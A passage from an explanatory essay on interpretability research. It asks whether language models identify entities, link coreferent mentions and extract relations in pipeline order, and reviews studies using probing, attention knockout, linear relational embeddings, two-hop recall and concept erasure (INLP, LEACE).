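| Pieces of a word joined | Llama2-7B | From the second of 32 layers |
| Boundaries of names readable | Llama-3.2-1B | From the first of 16 layers |
| Known and unknown names separated | Gemma 2 2B | Best from about layer 9 |
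| Types of names most readable | GPT-2 XL | Layers 30 to 36 of 48 |
| Best head for linking mentions | BERT-base | Layer 5 of 12 |

Only the last row concerns coreference, and it comes from an encoder, while the other four come from decoders.

In BERT-base, we can indirectly compare when a name's type becomes readable with when references are linked to it. In the example by Tenney and colleagues, the label for "toronto" changed from a city to a team somewhere between layers 3 and 7. The coreference head is in layer 5, so it works with the vectors from layer 4. If it linked a later "they" to "toronto", it might do so while the probe still labelled the name as a city. The type of "Marie Curie" is obvious from the words, so it would be readable long before the link. Easy names may therefore be typed before the link, and ambiguous ones around the same time or after it.

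This combines two studies that used different sentences and different methods, and one of the two examples was chosen because it was ambiguous. A direct test would use the same model and the same texts for both steps, with names whose type is clear only from context and pronouns that refer back to them. It would also change the model's internal representation of a name's type and check whether the pronoun's link changed.

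## How do language models represent relations between entities?

A classical relation extractor takes the sentence "Curie was born in Warsaw" and returns the triple (Marie Curie, city of birth, Warsaw). Much of the research on language models instead gives a model the words "Curie was born in" and studies how it produces "Warsaw". The extractor is given both entities and must identify the relation from the sentence, whereas the model is given one entity and the relation and must supply the other entity from what it learned in training. If the sentence were "Curie was born in Toronto", a good extractor would return Toronto, because its task is to extract what the text states.

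Extracting relations from a text and recalling them from training are easy to confuse because the vocabulary overlaps. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls completing "Beats Music is owned by" a basic information extraction setting, although the model is given no text that contains the answer. In a task between these two, the model answers a question about a text it has just been given.

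| Task | Given | Missing | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction | A sentence, "Curie", "Warsaw" | The relation | The sentence |
| Question about a text | A text, "Curie", "born in" | "Warsaw" | The text |
| Factual recall | "Curie", "born in" | "Warsaw" | The model's weights |

### Relations stated in the text

Only the first task is a stage of the classical pipeline, and it has the least evidence. The edge-probing study of BERT tested it on ordinary nouns, and the mixing weights were nearly uniform, so they didn't clearly link relations to particular layers. Without the rest of the sentence, using only the starting vectors of the two nouns, the probe already reached about two thirds of the F1 it reached with all the layers. The likely relation can be easy to guess from the nouns alone, as with "factory" and "suits".

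A probe can also guess the relation between two names from their entity types alone. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of a person and a city (50 places of residence, 30 birthplaces and 20 places of death) and 100 pairs of a person and an organisation (85 employers and 15 companies the person founded). A program that knows only the types and always picks the most frequent relation for each gets 50 + 85 = 135 of the 200 right, or 67.5 per cent. A probe that scores 75 per cent has therefore gained only 7.5 points by using the context. A stricter test would keep both names the same and change the relation, as in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie gave a lecture in Warsaw".

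Interventions can show more than probes, but what they show depends on where researchers measure the effect. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) combines linear probes with sparse autoencoders, the method used to find the features for known and unknown names. The paper removes the features most associated with one relation and counts how often the probe's answer changes, then adds such features and counts how often the answer switches to that relation. It measures only the probe's answer, so it does not claim that these features affect the words the model predicts.

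*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) measures the model's own predictions for the second task in the table. It studies how a model keeps track of several stated facts, each with an entity, a relation and an attribute. The hypothesis is that two directions in the hidden states, one for the entity and one for the relation, work like the row and column numbers of a grid. The signal was strongest in roughly layers 10 to 20, peaking at or near layer 15. Changing the hidden state along the two directions changed which attribute the model favoured, and the results formed a grid with one cell for each pair of entity and relation.

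Suppose a text gives the birthplaces and workplaces of Curie and Einstein, and the model is about to answer with Curie's birthplace. Moving its internal representation along the entity direction should make it answer with Einstein's birthplace, and moving it along the relation direction should make it answer with Curie's workplace. This is better evidence about stated relations than a probe score, because the model's output depends on the position in the grid of entities and relations. But the question already specifies which relation to look up, whereas a relation extractor has to work out from the wording of the text which relation holds. A position in the grid can also distinguish two relations without identifying either as "city of birth".

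### How a model recalls a fact

Recall has received much more attention. Geva and colleagues studied two decoders, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, on about 1,200 queries each. They kept only queries that the model answered correctly, so their account describes successful recall.

Their main tool was attention knockout, which stops one token from reading another at chosen layers. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

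$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij} + M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{q_{ik} + M_{ik}}}$$

where $q_{ij}$ measures how well the two tokens match. $M_{ij}$ is normally 0 for the tokens a decoder may read. Setting it to −∞ makes the weight zero, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. Geva and colleagues blocked the last token of the query from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. A single blocked layer would have left other routes open, and even with a range of layers some information may have crossed earlier.

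Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked at lower layers. Further experiments led them to describe recall as three steps:

1. Information about the subject gathers at its last token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the query.
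3. Attention uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's hidden state.

For the first step, they converted the hidden state of the subject's last token into a ranking of words and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers, nearly half did. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When they used the average of the subject's starting vectors instead, the share was only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. Switching off ten early feed-forward networks in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 per cent, so most of the information about the subject comes from the feed-forward networks.

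The information a language model gathers about an entity is a collection of associations rather than checked facts. GPT-2's associations for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". In "Marie Curie was born in", a decoder processes "Curie" before it sees "was born in", so the information it prepares there has to be usable for questions about her birthplace, her work and her prizes.

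The test of the third step was whether the output of attention at the last token already pointed to the final answer. It did in at least one layer of GPT-2 for 68.2 per cent of the queries, compared with 31.3 per cent for the feed-forward networks. The attribute was on average about the 1,000th most likely word in the subject's hidden state, so attention promoted it over many others. Feeding attention an early-layer version of the subject made extraction up to 50 per cent less frequent, which supports the view that the first step prepares the third.

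These proportions do not rule out other routes, and the division of labour may not be the same in every decoder. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of architectures, confirms that early feed-forward networks play a key role in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations in Qwen-type models are more concentrated in attention.

### One matrix for each relation

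If the subject's hidden state already holds the attribute in some form, getting it out might be a simple operation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear formula per relation can replace everything the model does between the subject and the answer. For a relation *r*, the formula is

$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

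Here *s* is the hidden state of the subject's last token at a middle layer, and *o* is the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. $W_r$ is a matrix, $b_r$ a vector and $\beta$ a scaling factor. In this linear relational embedding, the same $W_r$, $b_r$ and $\beta$ should map "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" and other musicians to their instruments.

Hernandez and colleagues didn't train it on labelled answers as one trains a probe. They took the values from the model itself, using its Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. If *F* is the model's own computation from *s* to *o*, and $J_i$ its Jacobian for example subject $s_i$, then

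$$W_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i, \qquad b_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

They used eight examples per relation. Suppose hidden states were single numbers and there were only two examples. At *s* = 2 the output is 5 and the slope is 0.8, and at *s* = 4 the output is 7 and the slope is 1.2. *W* is the average slope, 1.0, and *b* is the average of 5 − 0.8 × 2 and 7 − 1.2 × 4, which is 2.8. With $\beta$ = 1, the formula predicts 3 + 2.8 = 5.8 for a new subject with *s* = 3. In practice the averaged slopes were too shallow. In GPT-J, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2.25 increased the average agreement with the model from 43 to 59 per cent.

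The test set had 47 relations, of which 26 were factual. The others included the past tenses of verbs and the colours of fruit. Hernandez and colleagues considered only answers that the model got right and called the formula faithful when it predicted the same first token as the full model. For 48 per cent of the relations, it was faithful for most subjects. Its faithfulness for the capital of a country was 84 to 87 per cent, depending on the wording of the prompt. For the chief executive of a company, no linear method they tried got above 6 per cent, although GPT-J could name dozens of them. The formula tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, possibly because there are too many candidates to encode linearly at one layer.

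They also ran the formula backwards. To make the model give Miles Davis a guitar, they calculated the change to the subject's hidden state that should produce the new answer:

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

Here *o'* is the output for someone who does play the guitar. In practice the edits used an approximate inverse, because the exact one amplifies noise. With the best settings for each relation, they changed the answer as intended in 81 per cent of cases on average. So the subject's hidden state does influence the answer along the directions that the formula picks out. But for almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the formula predicted the model's answers. An edit only has to push the hidden state far enough towards the new answer, so it may succeed even if the formula describes the computation poorly.

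The formula can also separate what a text states from what a model recalls. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J texts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence a third time. It gave the true answer in only 2 per cent of cases. When they applied the formula for the relation to GPT-J's representation of the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54 per cent of cases and was among the top three in 71 per cent. The output followed the text, but the recalled fact could often still be decoded from the subject. A probe that finds "London" at "England" may therefore be detecting what the model recalls rather than what the text states.

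A formula with a single matrix works for capitals but not for chief executives. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on OLMo-3-7B and found a similar spread in success rates, from 87.5 per cent for capitals to 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. They then tried to predict each formula's success without using the relation. They applied a similar Jacobian method to a neutral prompt, the subject's name followed by "is known for", and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between this measure and the formula's success was 0.74.

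Linear decoding thus seems to work best when the subject is closely associated with the answer anyway, as countries are with their capitals but few people are with their fathers. On this reading, the matrix for "capital of" is evidence less of how the model represents a relation than of what it stores with a country's name. But the correlation leaves nearly half of the variation in ranks unexplained, and a formula can also look accurate because there are few possible answers. For "attended university", OLMo's predicted first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, which a formula can match without representing where anyone studied.

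### Questions that take two steps

To answer a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then from him to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 such two-step questions and tested six decoders. They discarded questions that a model could answer with part of the first step missing, for example if it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is".

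They looked for the entities with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. They counted a hidden state as containing John Lennon if the model then wrote about him. They tested the hidden states at the last token of "Imagine", where the description of the bridge entity ends, and at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared when the model answered correctly.

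| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at "Imagine" before the answer appears at the end of the question. Biran and colleagues concluded that the lower layers perform the first step and the upper layers the second, with information passing between the two positions in the middle layers. The fourth column complicates this a little, because in three of the models the bridge entity appears at the last token later, on average, than the answer does. The averages cover only cases where the method found the entity, and it found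 the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46 to 75 per cent of the correctly answered questions. In the rest, the method may have failed or the model may have answered by another route.

Biran and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. They suggest that the first step can finish too late. If John Lennon appears only at a high layer, the remaining layers may not contain the information about whom he married. They tested this with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a higher layer into a lower one and lets the model continue from there, so that the information passes through some layers twice. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

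That supports the explanation, but the figures come from a lenient test. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, and a case counted as a success if any one pair worked. The timing is also less consistent than the paper's title suggests. In four of the models, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

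*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of two-step questions, reports a sharper transition at layer 5 of the model it examined. Above that layer, at the position of the second relation, the probability of the relation's own token fell and the probability of the final answer rose.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represents "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". The researchers report that they could both see and manipulate this step, which is stronger evidence that the model uses it than being able to decode "Texas" would be. But this is a single example, and a model may not handle every two-step question this way.

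*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, a 2025 study of two-step tasks, found that in some cases the intermediate result was clearly readable inside the model, while in others the model seemed to go directly from the input to the answer. Patching hidden states from one task into another had clearly different effects in the two groups of cases. The effects were smaller for questions that lead from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters or chief executive, even where the intermediate result was readable.

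The most direct challenge to the two-step order comes from questions with more steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two, three and four steps. With two steps, Llama 3 8B followed the expected order: the bridge entity was first readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. With four steps, the answer was readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.6.

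They propose that the model recalls likely answers from the overall wording while it is still working through the steps. For instance, a question that ends by asking for a country's capital makes the names of capitals more probable whatever the country is. Interventions on the early layers at the end of the question had a strong effect in the weaker GPT-J and much less in Llama 3, so an early guess may appear in a model without contributing much to its answer. GPT-J's unfiltered averages for four-step questions also show no inversion, since the answer came at layer 9.5, after all three bridge entities, though only 42 questions were available for that comparison.

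### How much does this resemble a pipeline?

Two-step recall looks more like a pipeline than anything in BERT's probing results, because the second step needs a specific result from the first and can fail when that result comes late. But the resemblance is only in the timing. Both steps look up a fact about an entity, whereas the classical pipeline does a different job at each stage, first finding names, then linking mentions, then extracting relations. The fact that "Texas" comes before "Austin" therefore doesn't imply that a model resolves pronouns before it identifies relations.

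Recall of a single fact resembles the classical design even less. A classical extractor starts with two entities and decides how they are related, as if filling in a database. According to Geva and colleagues, a language model gathers many possible attributes of one entity and then uses the relation to select the second entity from among them, which is more like querying a database.

A program can also use the same component repeatedly. If CoreNLP has extracted that Dallas is in Texas, other software can look up Texas in the same table of facts, and a chain of four lookups needs only that one table. A transformer applies each layer once per token, so a second lookup in the same pass needs the relevant knowledge to be stored again in higher layers. Back-patching helps because it lets the model use the lower layers again.

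## Do a model's later stages depend on its earlier ones?

In two-step recall, one lookup depends on another, but a pipeline requires dependence between different tasks, such as finding names and extracting relations. Developers can measure this dependence by changing a component's input. *Beyond Rule-based Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction for Process Model Generation* (2023) describes a system that turns written descriptions of business processes into formal models. Its component for resolving references did far worse with names from the system's own name finder than with hand-annotated ones. Dependence can also be slight. In *CorefDRE* (2022), a document-level relation extractor lost only 1.81 F1 points without its representation of pronouns.

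The order of layers can't provide this kind of evidence. Even if the entity type of "University of Paris" is readable at a lower layer than Curie's employment there, the model may have computed both separately from the words, in which case removing the first would leave the second intact. Order can only count against dependence, since a model can't derive an early result from a later one.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

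A model might not use a result that a probe can read from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help distinguish the three answers. They trained other models on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense.

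The probes did about equally well on both. In one type of LSTM, a probe identified the tense of 82.8 per cent of sentences after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent but stayed nearly equal.

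They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c", which had nothing to do with the answer, into half of the strings, chosen at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

The experiments show that a model can carry information simply because its input contained it. A model given "Warsaw" would carry the word's usual entity type for this reason. The experiments don't show that BERT leaves entity types unused, because none of these models was a transformer and a much wider range of information helps with predicting words than with comparing sentences.

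A model can also fail to use information that it needs. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the second sentence right and the first wrong. On sentences with "promised", the smallest Qwen3 chat model answered only 25.0 per cent of questions correctly, although a probe recovered the right person in 90.3 per cent of cases.

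That contrast is less striking than it looks. It rests on only 24 sentences, in three languages, and the probe's score is the best from many layers and combinations of tokens. In the smaller models, the probes also failed to generalise to verbs that were missing from their training data, so they had probably learned which verbs behave like "promise". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 provides stronger evidence for the contrast, because its probe generalised to new verbs and was right every time, while the model itself chose the correct paraphrase for only 58.3 per cent of the sentences.

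Lu and colleagues then copied hidden states between runs to see at which layer this would correct the answer. In the models without chat training, the best layer was the one where the probe worked best. In the chat models it was about ten layers higher, and pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction had no effect. Lu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but if it holds up, a probe can detect a result well below the layer where the model can use it.

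### Removing a property from the hidden states

To test whether a model uses a property, one can remove it and see what gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT-base, using a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction that the classifier relied on, and repeats this until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction *w*, the removal is

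$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{|w|^2}\, w$$

Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, that the average noun is at (3, 1) and that the average verb is at (−1, −3). The first classifier finds the weights *w* = (3, 4) and calls a word a noun if its score, *w* · *h*, is positive. The average noun scores 13 and the average verb −15. Removing this direction moves them to

$$(3, 1) - \tfrac{13}{25}(3, 4) = (1.44, -1.08), \qquad (-1, -3) + \tfrac{15}{25}(3, 4) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

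The first classifier now gives every word a score of 0. But the two averages still differ, so a second classifier can do better than chance, and INLP removes that classifier's direction too. Every word is then at (0, 0), so the hidden states have lost the part of speech and everything else they contained.

BERT-base has 768 dimensions instead of two, but each round removes as many directions as the property has labels, so the same problem can arise. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT gave the right word after each removal when the word was visible in its input. The intact model was right about 94 per cent of the time.

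| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Accuracy, random directions | Accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Name labels | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

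A probe could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal. Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of a property that BERT uses, since removing it did 28 points more damage than removing random directions. Name labels also mattered, but less. For dependency labels, the method removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

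The results were similar when BERT had to predict a hidden word, which the intact model gets right about 57 per cent of the time. Without coarse part-of-speech information, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent on nouns. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and".

### Removing less

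INLP needs many rounds because its classifiers don't necessarily find the best direction to remove. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by the usual loss functions, if and only if all classes have the same average hidden state. In the example, the averages (3, 1) and (−1, −3) differ by (4, 4). Removing that direction moves both averages to (1, −1), so a single step is enough, and the words can still differ along the other dimension.

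LEACE gives the removal in closed form, which means that a formula replaces the repeated training:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state. *W* rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result prevents linear classifiers from detecting the property, while making the smallest possible average squared change to the hidden states.

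*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with both methods. The table again shows percentage accuracy on visible words. The intact model scored 94.1%.

| | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, directions removed | 779 | 765 | 240 |
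| INLP, property removed | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| INLP, random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| LEACE, directions removed | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| LEACE, property removed | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| LEACE, random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions now did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine parts of speech, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses either. With LEACE, removing the property did more damage than the control in all three cases. BERT therefore does seem to use dependency labels, but removing them lowers its score by about seven points instead of more than 85. A simpler method that projects out the differences between class averages gave similar results. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the test for name labels because the data were unavailable, so the evidence that BERT uses those still comes from INLP. *The Rediscovery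 Hypothesis* (2021) also used INLP and found that language models' predictions got worse without name labels. Of the annotations it compared, though, names were the least closely tied to the text and parts of speech the most.

### Which layers need the property?

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at one layer at a time and let BERT's later layers process the result. When the words were visible, removing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where accuracy fell by 41 points, although probes could easily detect this property at every layer. Removing name labels also did the most damage at layer 11. When the words were hidden, the damage was greatest around layers 3 and 12 for parts of speech and layer 4 for names. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test with visible words and also found the largest effect at layer 11. They removed only 17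 dimensions, whereas Elazar and colleagues had removed 360 using INLP.

This seems to contradict the pipeline, in which parts of speech matter early, but layer 11 may be where their loss is hardest to repair rather than where BERT uses them most. A removal there leaves only one layer to repair the damage. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech at one of the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of the information, and probe accuracy there ended up only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. After removals at higher layers, it was 17 to 46 points lower.

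One way to prevent such repairs is to erase the property again at every layer. Belrose and colleagues did this for parts of speech in seven decoders, working upwards from the first layer and recalculating the erasure each time. They measured the average number of bits that a model needs to encode one byte of text, where fewer is better:

| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Parts of speech erased | Word frequencies only |
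|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

They concluded that these models rely heavily on parts of speech, but the figure for Pythia 12B suggests that some of the damage has another cause. With part-of-speech information erased, the model did worse than a program that predicts tokens from their frequencies alone. Such a program needs no grammar, so the repeated erasures must have disrupted more than the model's use of grammar.

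The random control may miss such disruption because it matches the number of directions removed but not their importance. In a space of 768 dimensions, 17 random directions contain on average 17/768, or about 2 per cent, of a vector's squared length. The 17 directions that separate parts of speech may contain far more.

Even the cleanest of these results show only how erasing a stage affects word prediction. A model could use both parts of speech and entity types to predict words without using either to work out the other. Evidence for a pipeline would have to show that erasing an earlier stage affects a later one.

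### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. They studied decoders from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. A layer can be deleted because it only adds to the vectors it receives.

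The models retained 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. The last layer was also critical in some models, but much less so in GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) similarly reports that only the first layer was crucial when layers were deleted.

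The experiments are good evidence against a pipeline in which each stage occupies one layer. If CoreNLP ran its parser before its tagger, the parser would have no tags to work with. If a transformer tagged words at layer 5 and parsed them at layer 6, swapping those layers should do comparable damage.

Experiments that swap neighbouring layers reveal much less about a pipeline whose stages each span several layers. Suppose a model with 24 layers has four stages of six layers each. Of its 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, 20 lie within a stage, and swapping one of these pairs only changes the order of work inside that stage. Even a swap at a boundary delays only the last sixth of a stage, and the layers above can still use its result. To change the order of whole stages, one would have to exchange blocks of layers, such as 7 to 12 with 13 to 18. That would probably wreck the model, but perhaps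 only because each layer would receive vectors unlike any it received in training.

If a model still works after a result is deleted, that doesn't prove it didn't need the result either. Later layers may have produced the result again, as BERT's did after part-of-speech information was removed from early layers. Similarly, a classical system with two taggers in a row would still work without one of them, but it would still depend on tags.

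Averaging over many tokens may also hide effects on particular kinds of token, as Lad and colleagues acknowledge. If only 3 of 100 next tokens depend on knowing whom a pronoun refers to, a deletion that ruins coreference completely could still leave 97 per cent of the predictions unchanged. To apply their method to the pipeline, researchers would have to score names, coreference and relations separately after each deletion.

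### Four different stages

From these experiments and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that decoders go through four stages of their own:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence | Nearest classical stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Attention mostly to nearby tokens | Tokenisation, finding the boundaries of names |
| Feature engineering | Work out properties of tokens from context | Probes for word meaning improve towards the middle | Tagging, parsing, name types, roles, coreference, perhaps relations |
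| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidates for the next token | Neurons that favour particular tokens become common | None |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unneeded features and settle the final probabilities | Neurons that suppress tokens become common | None |

For the first stage, Lad and colleagues point to an attention head in the second layer of Pythia 2.8B that helps to join the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments". For the second, they trained probes to tell whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, and the probes did best in the middle layers. Next-token predictions made from the hidden states in those layers were still very uncertain, so the model seemed to represent the meaning without yet using it to predict the next token. Neurons that favour particular tokens appear from about the midpoint and are densest about 85 per cent of the way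 through the layers. In the final layers, suppressing neurons outnumber them.

This four-stage account only partly competes with the classical pipeline. CoreNLP only analyses text, whereas a decoder also has to predict the next token, which takes up roughly the upper half of its layers in this scheme. Nearly everything the pipeline describes would happen in the lower half, most of it in the single stage of feature engineering. The account does not specify whether the model identifies names before it resolves coreference within that stage, or whether one depends on the other.

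The division into stages is also a hypothesis about order. The evidence for each stage comes from a different measurement, and none of the experiments disrupts one stage and measures the effect on the next. Deleting the first layer comes closest to such a test, since it ruins everything that follows. But Lad and colleagues think this layer is an extension of the starting vectors, so deleting it leaves the model unable to identify the input words. Any analysis of a text would fail without that information, whether or not it worked in stages.

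### A test of dependence between stages

No published study seems to have erased entity types from a language model and then measured coreference or relation extraction. Elazar and colleagues measured word prediction and whether the property they had erased could be recovered. In interventions on binding and two-step recall, researchers have changed one result and observed another, but neither result was an entity type.

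Two studies give reason to expect that coreference and relation extraction depend on entity types. Khosla and Rose (2020), in *Using Type Information to Improve Entity Coreference Resolution*, improved coreference on four datasets by giving a BERT-based system the types of the mentions. *Learning from Context or Names?* (2020) compared relation extractors that saw entity names with ones that saw only entity types, and concluded that types are most of what such systems take from the names. But both studies changed the input of systems trained for the task. Adding types may help a system that doesn't normally infer them, so these results don't show that a language model's later stages use type information the model has computed itself.

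A direct test could use the Curie text. The model would first have to choose whether the text states that Curie was employed by the university, was physically there or had no connection with it. If it chooses employment, the experiment could continue like this:

1. Use LEACE to erase entity types from the hidden states, starting at a low layer and repeating the erasure at every layer above. With four types, this removes at most three directions per layer.
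2. Train new probes, including some that aren't linear, to check that the types are really gone. The check should cover other tokens as well, because attention may have copied a type there.
3. Ask the model for the relation again.

The test would need many such texts about invented people, because a model may remember where Curie worked. It would also need separate texts for coreference, because gender alone is enough to rule out Warsaw as the referent of "she". Those texts should use a "they" that could refer to either a person or an organisation.

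The main difficulty is to separate the loss of the type from general damage. A control should therefore change the hidden states by the same *amount* as the erasure, in directions unrelated to type, and not just remove the same number of directions. The model should also do a second task that doesn't require types, such as identifying the tense of "worked". The results for 100 texts might be:

| Correct answers (invented) | Intact model | Types erased | Control change of equal size |
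|---|---|---|---|
| Employment relation | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Tense of "worked" | 95 | 92 | 91 |

Erasing the types makes the model miss 30 employment relations, but the control makes it miss 10, so only 20 of the 30 are evidence of dependence. Both changes impair tense about equally, so the erasure probably wasn't just more destructive in general. Restoring the erased part of the hidden states should then bring the relations back. If the model had found 79 relations with the types erased, the loss of 11 would be no evidence of dependence, because the control loses almost as many.

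Another problem is that entity types and relations are correlated. Employers are nearly always organisations, so erasing "organisation" may directly erase some of the evidence for "employer". *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the labels of a chosen task. If that task were predicting the relation, the erasure would leave more of the direct evidence in place.

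Replacing the type of "University of Paris" would be more convincing than erasing it. One could do this by moving the name's hidden states from the average for organisations to the average for cities. Suppose the model then answered that Curie was merely in Paris, as a classical extractor might. If an equally large change in another direction didn't cause this mistake, general damage would be a poor explanation for it.

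If the model still chose employment, it might have inferred the relation from "worked at" without using the type. But LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can detect, so the model might also have used type information that LEACE left behind. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can erase the rest without damaging the hidden states. The result would therefore be convincing evidence that the model didn't depend on the type only if the non-linear probes in step 2 had also failed to recover it.

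## Do models learn the stages in pipeline order during training?

CoreNLP runs its tagger before its parser on every text, regardless of which its programmers wrote first. Similarly, the order in which information becomes readable across a neural network's layers can differ from the order in which the network acquires its abilities during training. Every training step adjusts all the layers, so a model could learn to link pronouns at layer 9 before it learns to recognise names at layer 4, or learn both at the same time.

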